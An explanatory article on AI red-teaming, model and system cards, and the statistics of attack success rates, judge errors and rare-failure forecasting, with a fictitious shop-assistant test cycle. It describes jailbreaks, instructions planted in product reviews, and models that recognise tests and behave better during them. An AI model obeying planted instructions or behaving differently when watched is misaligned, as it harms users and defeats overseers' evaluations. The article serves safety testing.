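# Red-teaming, continuous adversarial testing and model cards for AI systems

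## What red-teaming and model cards are

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary, with permission, to find its failures. AI developers do it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to the products that companies build on them. The testers report the failures to engineers, who fix what they can. The developer then publishes some of the results in a model card, a structured document that states a model's intended use, test results and limits. A system card is longer and also covers the model's safeguards and the product around it. Companies and governments decide whether to release a model partly on the basis of test results, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

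### Origins

The "red" in red-teaming comes from the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union. By the 1970s, US government agencies and their contractors were using "tiger teams" to test the security of shared computers by trying to break in, and the teams nearly always succeeded. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified systems. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon formed red teams to argue against the assumptions in a plan before anyone acted on it.

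AI red-teaming draws mostly on the attacking half of this tradition. Microsoft founded an AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team began with ordinary security holes and inputs that fool older machine-learning models. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited outside specialists in fields from nuclear risk to education to test early versions of the model and versions whose protections were still being developed, according to *AI Red Teaming* (2023), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In the summer of 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest public AI red-teaming exercise up to then. That October, a US executive order, since rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

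That definition is broad. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises and found no agreement on scope or method. One examined risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some teams stopped after a single round, while others used each round to choose the next target. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024), Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI count public trust among the benefits of red-teaming. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues see a danger in using it to build trust, and call it "security theater" when a developer offers red-teaming as the answer to every risk. A company's statement that it has red-teamed its model is therefore of little use unless the company also says who attacked what, and with which resources.

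Penetration testing and benchmarking are related practices with clearer definitions. In a penetration test, authorised experts simulate a cyberattack on a computer system to find security weaknesses. A benchmark gives every model the same fixed tasks so that their scores can be compared. Red-teamers adapt to the system they are testing and can find harms that no benchmark covers yet, but their results are less reliable. Bengio and colleagues point out that a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little time or access.

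### What changes when the target is a language model

A typical software vulnerability is a single mistake, such as a form that accepts unchecked input. A tester can reproduce it, a programmer can explain it, and a small change to the code often fixes it. Harmful replies from a language model are harder to reproduce, explain and fix.

A model generates its replies partly by chance, so it may refuse a request nine times and then give a harmful answer to the same request. Testers therefore have to repeat their tests. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it wrote descriptions of office scenes that did not specify anyone's sex, ran each description 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A single picture of a male boss and a female secretary would not have shown that the generator was biased.

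The inputs are ordinary language, so an attacker can write them without programming. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Safeguards here are anything that stops misuse, including refusals that the developer has trained into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, account checks and monitoring. One common filter is a classifier, a separate model that checks requests or replies and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as attacks that a computer optimises mathematically, and sometimes better.

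Plain-language attacks can also reach a model without going through the user. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user. This works because the model receives that material and the instructions it is meant to follow as one stream of text, and has trouble telling them apart.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. For more than a decade, for example, researchers have studied doctored images that fool image-recognition software, with little progress. Ordinary computing also has a few such weaknesses, including a family of flaws in modern processors. The industry manages these by blocking each known exploit and adding other defences.

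Finally, testers need a written policy that defines "failure" before they can count failures. A database that exposes its password file to a stranger has plainly failed, but whether a chatbot fails when it discusses the dose of a medicine depends on who asks, in what setting, and what the developer has promised. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) accordingly argue that researchers should test against clear product specifications before they turn to abstract ethical principles.

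### Three questions that testers ask

Some red-teaming tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as give real help to somebody building a weapon. Refusals can hide what the model is able to do, so developers sometimes give experts a version that doesn't refuse. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show the most it can do, because a half-hearted test makes a strong model look weak. Several developers have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require them to strengthen safeguards or withhold release.

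Once a model has crossed a threshold, testing whether its safeguards hold becomes pressing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a test that starts from the developer's written argument that the safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Testers identify the assumptions behind the argument and look for cases that break them. They must cover every way of accessing the model, including services that let customers retrain it on their own data, since harmful data could erode its refusals. An attacker's main goal is a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain and so lets the attacker ask a long series of questions without having to defeat the safeguards each time.

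Red-teaming can also test whether a model behaves as intended when nobody is attacking it. Here the threat may come from the model itself, a problem Sinha and colleagues compare to that of a disloyal employee. These tests also cover ordinary users. Microsoft's testers have posed as people who are grieving or who talk of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot responds. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a particular problem for these tests. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the result is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Models increasingly recognise tests and act differently in them, according to Bengio and colleagues.

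Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. For example, a model may be vulnerable to every jailbreak but have no dangerous capabilities. A very capable model may resist every attack and still delete the wrong files while doing a task for a legitimate user.

The distinction also helps with the dispute over whether a red team should test the model or the whole product. Sinha and colleagues argue for the product, because attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on red-teaming in computer security. No team in the security papers had attacked an AI component, and the AI papers left out whole stages of a normal security test, such as scanning the target. Their opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that a borrowed structure could stifle a young field.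 Sinha and colleagues have the better case on safeguards, since filters and account checks lie outside the model. Dangerous capability, however, is a property of the model in every product that uses it, so testers can reasonably study it on its own.

### One test cycle, from threat model to card

Suppose an online home appliance shop puts an AI assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions, reads product reviews and order records, and can pay refunds of up to 100 euros. The shop and its figures are fictitious.

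The team starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause harm, to whom and how. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to begin with the harm and work backwards. The shop's team settles on three cases. In the first, a customer talks the assistant into a refund he is not owed. In the second, an outsider plants instructions in a product review so that other customers receive a fraudulent link. In the third, which involves no attacker, the assistant tells a customer whose heater smells of burning to keep using it.

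The wording of the instructions given to testers can affect how many attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions that ranged from no definition of harm to detailed lists with criteria for each category. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and had the same attacking model follow each version against five targets, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Versions with examples were associated with more successful attacks, and versions with an explicit definition of harm with fewer. Very broad or very exact descriptions of the risk worked better than those in between. The attackers in this experiment were software, so the effect on human testers may differ. If it carries over, the shop would do better to give its testers examples and keep the full definition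 for whoever marks the results.

The testers now try 40 approaches to the refund, ten times each. A judge, either a person or a model, decides whether each of the 400 replies counts as a failure. In automated red-teaming, software fills all the roles. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as an attack model, a target model and a judge model. Microsoft's team found model judges adequate for simple matters such as hate speech but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where it used specialists. Refunds are easy to judge because the order records show what the shop owed.

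The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts judged successful, under a stated number of tries and a stated judge. The shop's figures show why the number of tries matters. The judge counts 18 successes in 400 attempts, a rate of 4.5% per attempt. But five of the 40 approaches succeeded at least once in ten tries, a rate of 12.5% per approach. The best of the five worked in nine of its ten tries, so the average understates the risk from a customer who finds that approach.

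Severity combines how likely a failure is with how much harm it does. The refund trick is frequent and costs at most 100 euros each time. The planted link worked only twice, but it affects customers who did nothing wrong. The bad advice about the heater turned up once in 200 ordinary questions, but it could cause a house fire, so it ranks as the most severe.

The next step is to fix the problems, which at Microsoft is the job of the product teams rather than the red team. The shop stops letting the model decide refunds. Instead, ordinary code checks the order and pays only what the records allow, however persuasive the customer is. A filter removes links to other websites. A classifier detects reports of smoke, burning or electric shock and replaces the model's reply with a fixed safety notice.

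In the retest, the team repeats the old attacks, tries new ones aimed at the fixes, and adds some harmless questions. The refund attacks all fail, but the classifier also flags customers who ask why their toaster burns the bread, so it is sent back for adjustment. Majumdar and colleagues insist on this stage because they consider red-teaming to be only for show unless the organisation tracks the problems it finds, fixes them, and checks that the fixes cause no new ones.

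Last, the shop records in its card entry what the team attacked, how many times and with which judge, what the shop changed, and what problems remain. For instance, planted text can still influence the assistant's product advice, even though the links are gone.

### Why the cycle repeats

Continuous adversarial testing repeats this cycle for each training checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), for each update, and while the product is in use. Abilities can appear between checkpoints, and a developer who tests only the finished model learns of them late.

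Updates invalidate old test results in less obvious ways. The shop's supplier may replace the underlying model, or the shop may let the assistant change delivery addresses. After either change, the earlier model card no longer describes the current product. Attacks also change after release, because attackers trade jailbreaks on public forums and have far more time than any red team.

Red-teaming also has no natural end. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that if a model has any chance of giving a particular reply, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it. If so, training can make jailbreaks harder but not impossible, and the sensible goal, long accepted in computer security, is to make an attack cost more than it brings in. Microsoft pursued this goal with its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair.

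### Model cards and system cards

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in their 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes, among other things, the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, which described at length the work of outside testers and the protections OpenAI had added.

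The change of name reflects a change in what the document covers. A model's developer can report how often the model on its own obeys instructions planted in a text, but the developer cannot know that a shop using the model has moved its refunds into ordinary code or filters out external links. Those facts belong in a card for the shop's whole system, and a customer who wants to know whether the assistant is safe to use needs them more than the developer's figure.

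## What a test result can prove

The appliance shop's two attack success rates, 4.5% per attempt and 12.5% per approach, are both correct, but more tries or a stricter judge would have produced different rates. An attack success rate depends on the model, the attack, the number of tries, the judge and the sample of requests. A trivial failure also counts as much as a serious one unless the testers rate severity separately.

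### When two rates are comparable

Researchers mostly quote these rates to make comparisons, for instance to claim that one model is safer than another or that a new attack beats an old one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for such claims. It treats an observed rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, given a stated range of harmful requests, stated limits on the attacker and a stated definition of success. The first condition is that the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. In medicine, for example, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one isn't meaningful, however many patients are enrolled. The second condition is that each observed rate must be a sound measurement of its own probability.

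Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, against 31% for an established attack. But they collected 392 replies to each request and scored the one that looked most harmful, while the established attack got only one reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per reply will succeed at least once in 392 replies 98% of the time. The new attack may still be better, but we can't tell from these two success rates because the attacks had different numbers of tries.

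Chouldechova and colleagues then tested a smaller Llama 2 model without a jailbreak. They sent it 160 plain requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88% on that model, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Still, anyone who reports the best of many tries for a sophisticated attack should first show that it beats sending the plain request the same number of times.

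The second condition can fail because of the requests. Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were innocuous, such as a question about how paid subscriptions work on adult websites. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if a model complied; seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

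### What zero failures show

Suppose testers send a model n independent requests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983.

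AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 entries. If a model fails on none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/520, or 0.58% (the exact formula gives 0.57%, about one in 174). A model that fails more often than that would pass all 520 less than one time in twenty. A service that receives a million such requests a day could stay within this bound and still fail about 5,700 times a day.

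A bound shows which failure rates are hard to reconcile with the data, but not how far a clean result should change anyone's opinion of the model. In the July preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

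A test of 520 requests with no failures is strong evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. If a dangerous model fails on 0.1% of requests and an acceptable one on 0.05%, the dangerous model will get through the test without a failure 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the probability of the dangerous model at about 44%, down from 50%. If the failure rates are 1% and 0.5% instead, that probability drops to about 7%.

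To divide the odds of the dangerous model by a factor k, testers need about 2 × ln(k)/p clean trials, where p is the dangerous model's failure rate. Kaur gives these figures:

| Clean trials needed to divide the odds by | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

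The factor to aim for depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is dangerous, and thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, needs the factor in the bottom row.

Kaur assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials. If the dangerous model's failure rate is below about one in 72,000, even a test with no failures can't halve the odds that the model being tested is the dangerous one. Kaur argues that testers worried about harms that rare should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for longer lists of requests. Kaur doesn't claim that help with weapons falls below this boundary, because nobody has measured those rates well. The boundary also depends more on some of Kaur's assumptions than on others. Comparing the dangerous model with one that never fails, instead of one that fails half as often,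 would only halve the number of trials needed. Running ten times as many trials would make the boundary ten times lower.

At the 0.1% rate, one failure in 520 requests gives a ratio of 1.54, which is stronger evidence than no failures. Kaur also correctly finds that at a 1% rate, no failures is stronger evidence than one. This is easy to misread, because one failure at that rate still favours the acceptable model. A dangerous model would be expected to fail about five times in 520 requests. A reproducible failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful reply, regardless of how many other tests find no failures.

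### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A trial by skilled attackers can provide far more evidence than a trial from a fixed list of requests. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need roughly 4,400 clean requests to do as much at the 0.1% rate. A second hypothetical campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. Five consecutive failures of this campaign are weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than one failure of the first. If the two percentages are equal, a failed campaign provides no evidence. The same reasoning applies to any test: a high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test, because the attack may work on every model.

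Testers can measure the first percentage by running the campaign against a model they know has the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never publish how often their own testers catch them. The second is harder to measure because testers must first agree on a model that counts as acceptable. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would make the campaign seem better than it is at telling dangerous models from acceptable ones.

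### Trials that are not independent

The formulas above assume that trials are independent, but test writers usually produce requests from templates and paraphrases, so a model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and 520 requests provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.58% to about 1.1%, or to about 2% with families of 25. The correction is approximate, but a clean result is always less informative when requests in the same family tend to produce the same result.

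An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires someone with no knowledge of the first to start over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to overstate their results by counting every message as a trial.

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports how many test prompts drew a harmful reply, but not how many replies were harmful. On four of 328 prompts, the model gave a reply that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. The testers sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Without the number of harmful replies, readers can't calculate the rate per reply, which matters most to users.

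Even perfectly independent trials can't show how a system handles kinds of request that the test leaves out. Kaur compared two popular lists of harmful requests with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. The requests on the lists resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This is unsurprising, since few users are attackers, and it doesn't show how well the lists match real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check this.

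### Many tries at the same request

An attacker can repeat a failed request. If each try has an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − 0.002)^K, which is about 3% for 15 tries and 86% for 1,000. A tester who stops after 15 tries will usually report that the attack failed, even though an attacker who makes 1,000 tries will usually succeed.

Real attempts don't follow this curve exactly, partly because the chance of success varies between requests. Two models can have the same average success rate of 0.2% over 100 requests but differ under repeated attempts. If every request to the first model has a 0.2% chance, about 86 of the 100 will succeed within 1,000 tries. If one request to the second has a 20% chance and the other 99 have none, only one will ever succeed. A test with one try per request can't tell these models apart. Attackers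 also learn from refusals, which raises their chances, and a provider may close their accounts, which ends the series.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repetition in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five fairly small open models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it answered once with randomness switched off. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 63.9%, and for Phi-4 it rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Llama looked safer than Qwen at first but less safe after about 1,000 samples.

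These results also show that the chance of succeeding varies widely between requests. If every request to Llama-3.1-8B had at least a 0.1% chance per try, practically all of them would have succeeded within 10,000 tries, but about a quarter did not.

Small changes of wording can also affect the result. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, the chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the most effective paraphrase raised the estimated chance from about one in a million to 19%. Nobody had designed the paraphrases as attacks, so ordinary users could use similar wordings by accident. A tester who repeats one wording thousands of times may therefore learn little about how the model responds to the same request worded differently.

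Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, and Angell and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer samples. They sample from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more readily, then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The weighted average is an estimate of the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

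### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

Testing can miss rare failures that later appear in deployment. If one prompt in a hundred million triggers a harmful reply, a test with a million prompts will probably find none, but a service that handles ten billion prompts will produce about a hundred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a team mostly from Anthropic tried to predict such failures from small samples.

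The team estimates the probability p of a harmful reply to each test request, even one that the model usually refuses, and converts it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The team draws a line through the ten highest scores and extends it to estimate, for example, the score that one request in 90,000 will exceed.

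The misuse experiments used automatically written requests for instructions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the team used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

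An estimate within a factor of ten is useful when the risk may span many orders of magnitude. But most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. In 75% of cases in a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time. The experiments were also easier to predict than real deployment, because Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the "deployment" requests from the same source and their simulated attackers did not adapt.

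Later checks have given mixed results. Angell and colleagues repeated the exercise with estimates for any harmful answer instead of the fixed sentence, and their predictions for unseen requests were close. But the test was easy because they had split 7,725 paraphrases of the same 309 requests at random, so the test sample contained other paraphrases of most of the "unseen" requests. The larger group was also little more than twice the size of the smaller.

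Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real user prompts labelled "toxic" to forecast the highest probability that a model would open its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, by a factor of about 60 in one case that they chose because the error was large. The method's ordinary statistical noise usually pushes forecasts slightly too high, so it does not explain these results. The highest scores may curve upwards away from the line used for the forecast. Alternatively, deployment may contain a rare kind of prompt that the small sample happens to lack, in which case the line describes only the ordinary prompts.

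No forecaster can fix that second problem if results on ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst failures fall on the line. In an artificial game where users tried to extract a password, this reduced the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60. They have tried such training only on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

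A different approach, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), is to take past user conversations, have the new model write the next reply, and count the bad replies. The developer can then publish the expected rates before release and compare them with the actual rates afterwards. This makes the test requests realistic, but small samples still limit what the test can show. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the simulation loses precision when failures are rare.

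Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. Their method might find the worst tenth of the replies, then search among similar prompts for the worst tenth of those, and so on. Three such steps reach a one-in-a-thousand event, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The estimate can take as few as 200 replies. So far they have applied the method to replies that run on too long or repeat themselves, using artificially generated prompts. The estimates changed substantially with the set of prompts, and the researchers warn against treating them as failure rates in real use.

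### When the judge is wrong

All these figures depend on a judge, either a person or a program, to decide which replies are harmful. Suppose a model gives 10,000 replies, of which ten (0.1%) are harmful, and the judge catches 95% of harmful replies but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the ten harmful replies and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones, for a total of about 209. The reported rate of harmful replies will then be about 2.1%, which is 21 times the true rate.

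In general, the expected flag rate is s × a + f × (1 − a), where a is the true rate of harmful replies, s is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless replies that it flags. Testers can solve this for a, but when harms are rare the answer is sensitive to small errors in f. If f is really 2.0% and the testers believe it is 2.1%, the corrected figure is below zero. It is safer to have people read the 209 flagged replies, because they would find nearly all the harmful ones with a fiftieth of the work of reading everything.

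Repeated sampling magnifies false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, then with 10,000 samples per request it would flag at least one reply on 63% of requests that never drew a harmful one. Angell and colleagues report that an automatic judge found harmful replies to 74.0% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B. Some of that figure could be error, but probably not most of it, because the same judge found harmful replies to only 17.9% of the requests on Olmo-3-7B. False alarms could explain the difference only if the judge made many more of them on Llama's replies.

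Judges can make different kinds of mistakes on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but because its mistakes differ, one model appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. They also cite a real instance in which automatic judges often mistook a harmless habit of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful reply and rarely made that mistake with other models. To compare models, testers therefore need the judge's error rates for each model and each attack, not just its overall accuracy.

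It is often unclear what the judge should look for. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left it to their judge model.

Wan and colleagues ran eight common automatic judges on the same 1,040 replies from Llama-2 and Llama-3 under one attack. One of the researchers labelled every reply by hand. By the hand labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% to Llama-3, a difference that chance could easily produce. The automatic judges gave figures from 1.9% to 7.7%, and their results differed on which model was weaker. One gave 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while another gave 3.5% and 7.7%.

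The two judges made different mistakes. The first missed many of Llama-3's replies to requests for fake news and fake reviews. The second, which saw the replies without the requests, flagged dozens of Llama-3's refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Other disagreements were about the meaning of harm. A model asked for fake news may write an absurd story that would fool nobody. This complies with the request but does little damage, and judges differ on whether it counts as harmful. The success rate also depends on the cut-off on the rating scale. With one judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

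One person made the hand labels and the test used two older models, so the labels are a reference point rather than the truth. The eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but successes were rare, and 39 of the 48 that the researcher had marked by hand were among the 112 replies on which the judges disagreed. When Wan and colleagues added a far stronger attack, which disables refusals inside the model, every judge scored it at least 58 percentage points above the first. The choice among these judges could not have reversed that result, but it could explain a gap of two or three points between models.

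## Tests by people: experts, crowds and competitions

A judge can score only the attacks that somebody tried. The findings of a human test therefore depend on who the testers are, what their instructions ask for and how much time they have. Developers and governments use five main designs:

| Design | Testers | Instructions | Judges | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The developer's own staff | A threat model and inside knowledge of the product | The team, with specialists for difficult fields | Harms that are not on the company's list |
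| Hired experts | Specialists in, say, biology or medicine | One field of risk, in detail | The experts themselves | Other fields, and failures too rare for a small sample |
| Paid crowd | Online workers | A short, open-ended task | The workers themselves | Attacks and errors that only a specialist would recognise |
| Public event | Anyone who enrols or attends | A set of challenges and a time limit | Volunteers or fixed rules | Attacks that take longer than the event |
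| Prize competition | Volunteers, many of them skilled | An exact target for each scenario | Software, with people for appeals | Harms that carry no prize |

### Staff, specialists and paid crowds

In-house testers know the product and can test it again after every change. Microsoft's team has tested more than 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude from that work that people are still needed even when software writes the attacks, partly because recognising an insult or a stereotype in another language takes cultural knowledge. Critics doubt that a company's staff can find everything. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) lists three of their complaints: in-house testers often know too much about what they are testing, they work from the developer's own list of harms, and they are too alike.

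Outside specialists bring knowledge that a developer's staff lack. A biologist, for example, can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work, which most other testers can't. In 2025 OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to test its protections against biological misuse, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the institute models without guardrails. But specialists are scarce, so their tests tend to be small. The US Defense Department used a crowd to test chatbots for military medicine and announced about 800 findings. According to CDO Magazine, the department expects to turn the results into benchmarks for judging future suppliers.

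The best-known study with a paid crowd is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, tried to "make the AI behave badly", and then rated their own success. They made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. The first type was a plain language model, and the second had instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third generated several replies and showed the least harmful ones. Anthropic had trained the fourth on human ratings of its replies. Larger models of this fourth type were harder to attack, while the other three types showed no clear trend with size.

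A small team of experts could hardly have compared so many models. The workers' ratings are less useful for technical harms, because someone without training in chemistry can't tell a working recipe from one that only sounds plausible. The models are long out of date, but the attacks are still in use. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists the collection as one of four major datasets for red-teaming.

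### What the instructions ask for

Workers told to make a model behave badly must each decide what "badly" means. A simulation by Feffer and colleagues, in which software followed 45 versions of real instructions, suggests how much the wording can matter. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% with an explicit definition of harm and 18.7% without one. It was 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium-length ones and 19.2% for long ones. Precision made less difference, with rates of 18.3% for the broadest descriptions of the risk, 16.1% for the middle level and 17.3% for the most exact.

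These averages hide differences between kinds of harm. The most specific wording did best only for psychological harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell steadily from 14.6% to 12.5% as the wording became more specific. Against the largest target model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions said only "physical harm", but 5.3% succeeded when they named a particular poison. A team given the broad instruction would report more successes, but many could involve milder harms.

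Switching to another kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as switching to another target model (1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that when an exercise finds few harms of some kind, its instructions may be a reason, as well as the model. Still, the four properties of the wording together explain only about 6% of the variation in attack success. Adding the target model, the kind of harm and the original text raises this to about 10%.

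The results for examples and definitions are also less certain than those for precision. The researchers varied precision themselves, but the examples and definitions were already in the five original texts, so some other feature of those texts may have caused the differences. A single model judged all the replies. The main patterns did reappear when the researchers used a stronger commercial model as attacker and as target.

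Interviews suggest that people's professional backgrounds shape how they approach red-teaming, even before they read any instructions. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues spoke to 22 practitioners who build or evaluate collections of attack prompts. Some treated red-teaming as open exploration, others as a classification task. They tended to overlook who the user is, where the conversation takes place and what kind of interaction it is. Some harms emerge only over many turns, or in a language or culture that the dataset leaves out. All these habits would make a list of single-turn English prompts look more complete than it is, though a sample of 22 can't show how common they are.

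### Open events

The DEF CON exercise of 2023 was a competition in the style of a quiz board, in which participants chose from a set of challenges and tried to get past the guardrails of eight language models. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) lists the themes as information integrity, privacy and harm to society. According to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), researchers at Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped to run the event, said afterwards that public red-teaming could not cover everything. For instance, the exercise tested only text, although models that produce images, sound and video create further risks.

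Judging takes a lot of work when anyone can report anything. At DEF CON's second exercise, a team of judges worked all weekend to assess every report by hand, according to *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, an analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The analysis adds that deciding what counts as a failure is often still subjective.

The US standards agency NIST avoided much of this difficulty by choosing failures that anyone can recognise. In autumn 2024, it worked with Humane Intelligence on a pilot exercise open to every adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant produce errors or nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* told them to make each application cross the "redlines" in a test packet. According to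 NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), these packets described unsafe behaviour and stood in for the rules that a real product would have. The drawback of such clear rules is that we learn little from an extracted spoiler about whether the same model would help somebody build a weapon.

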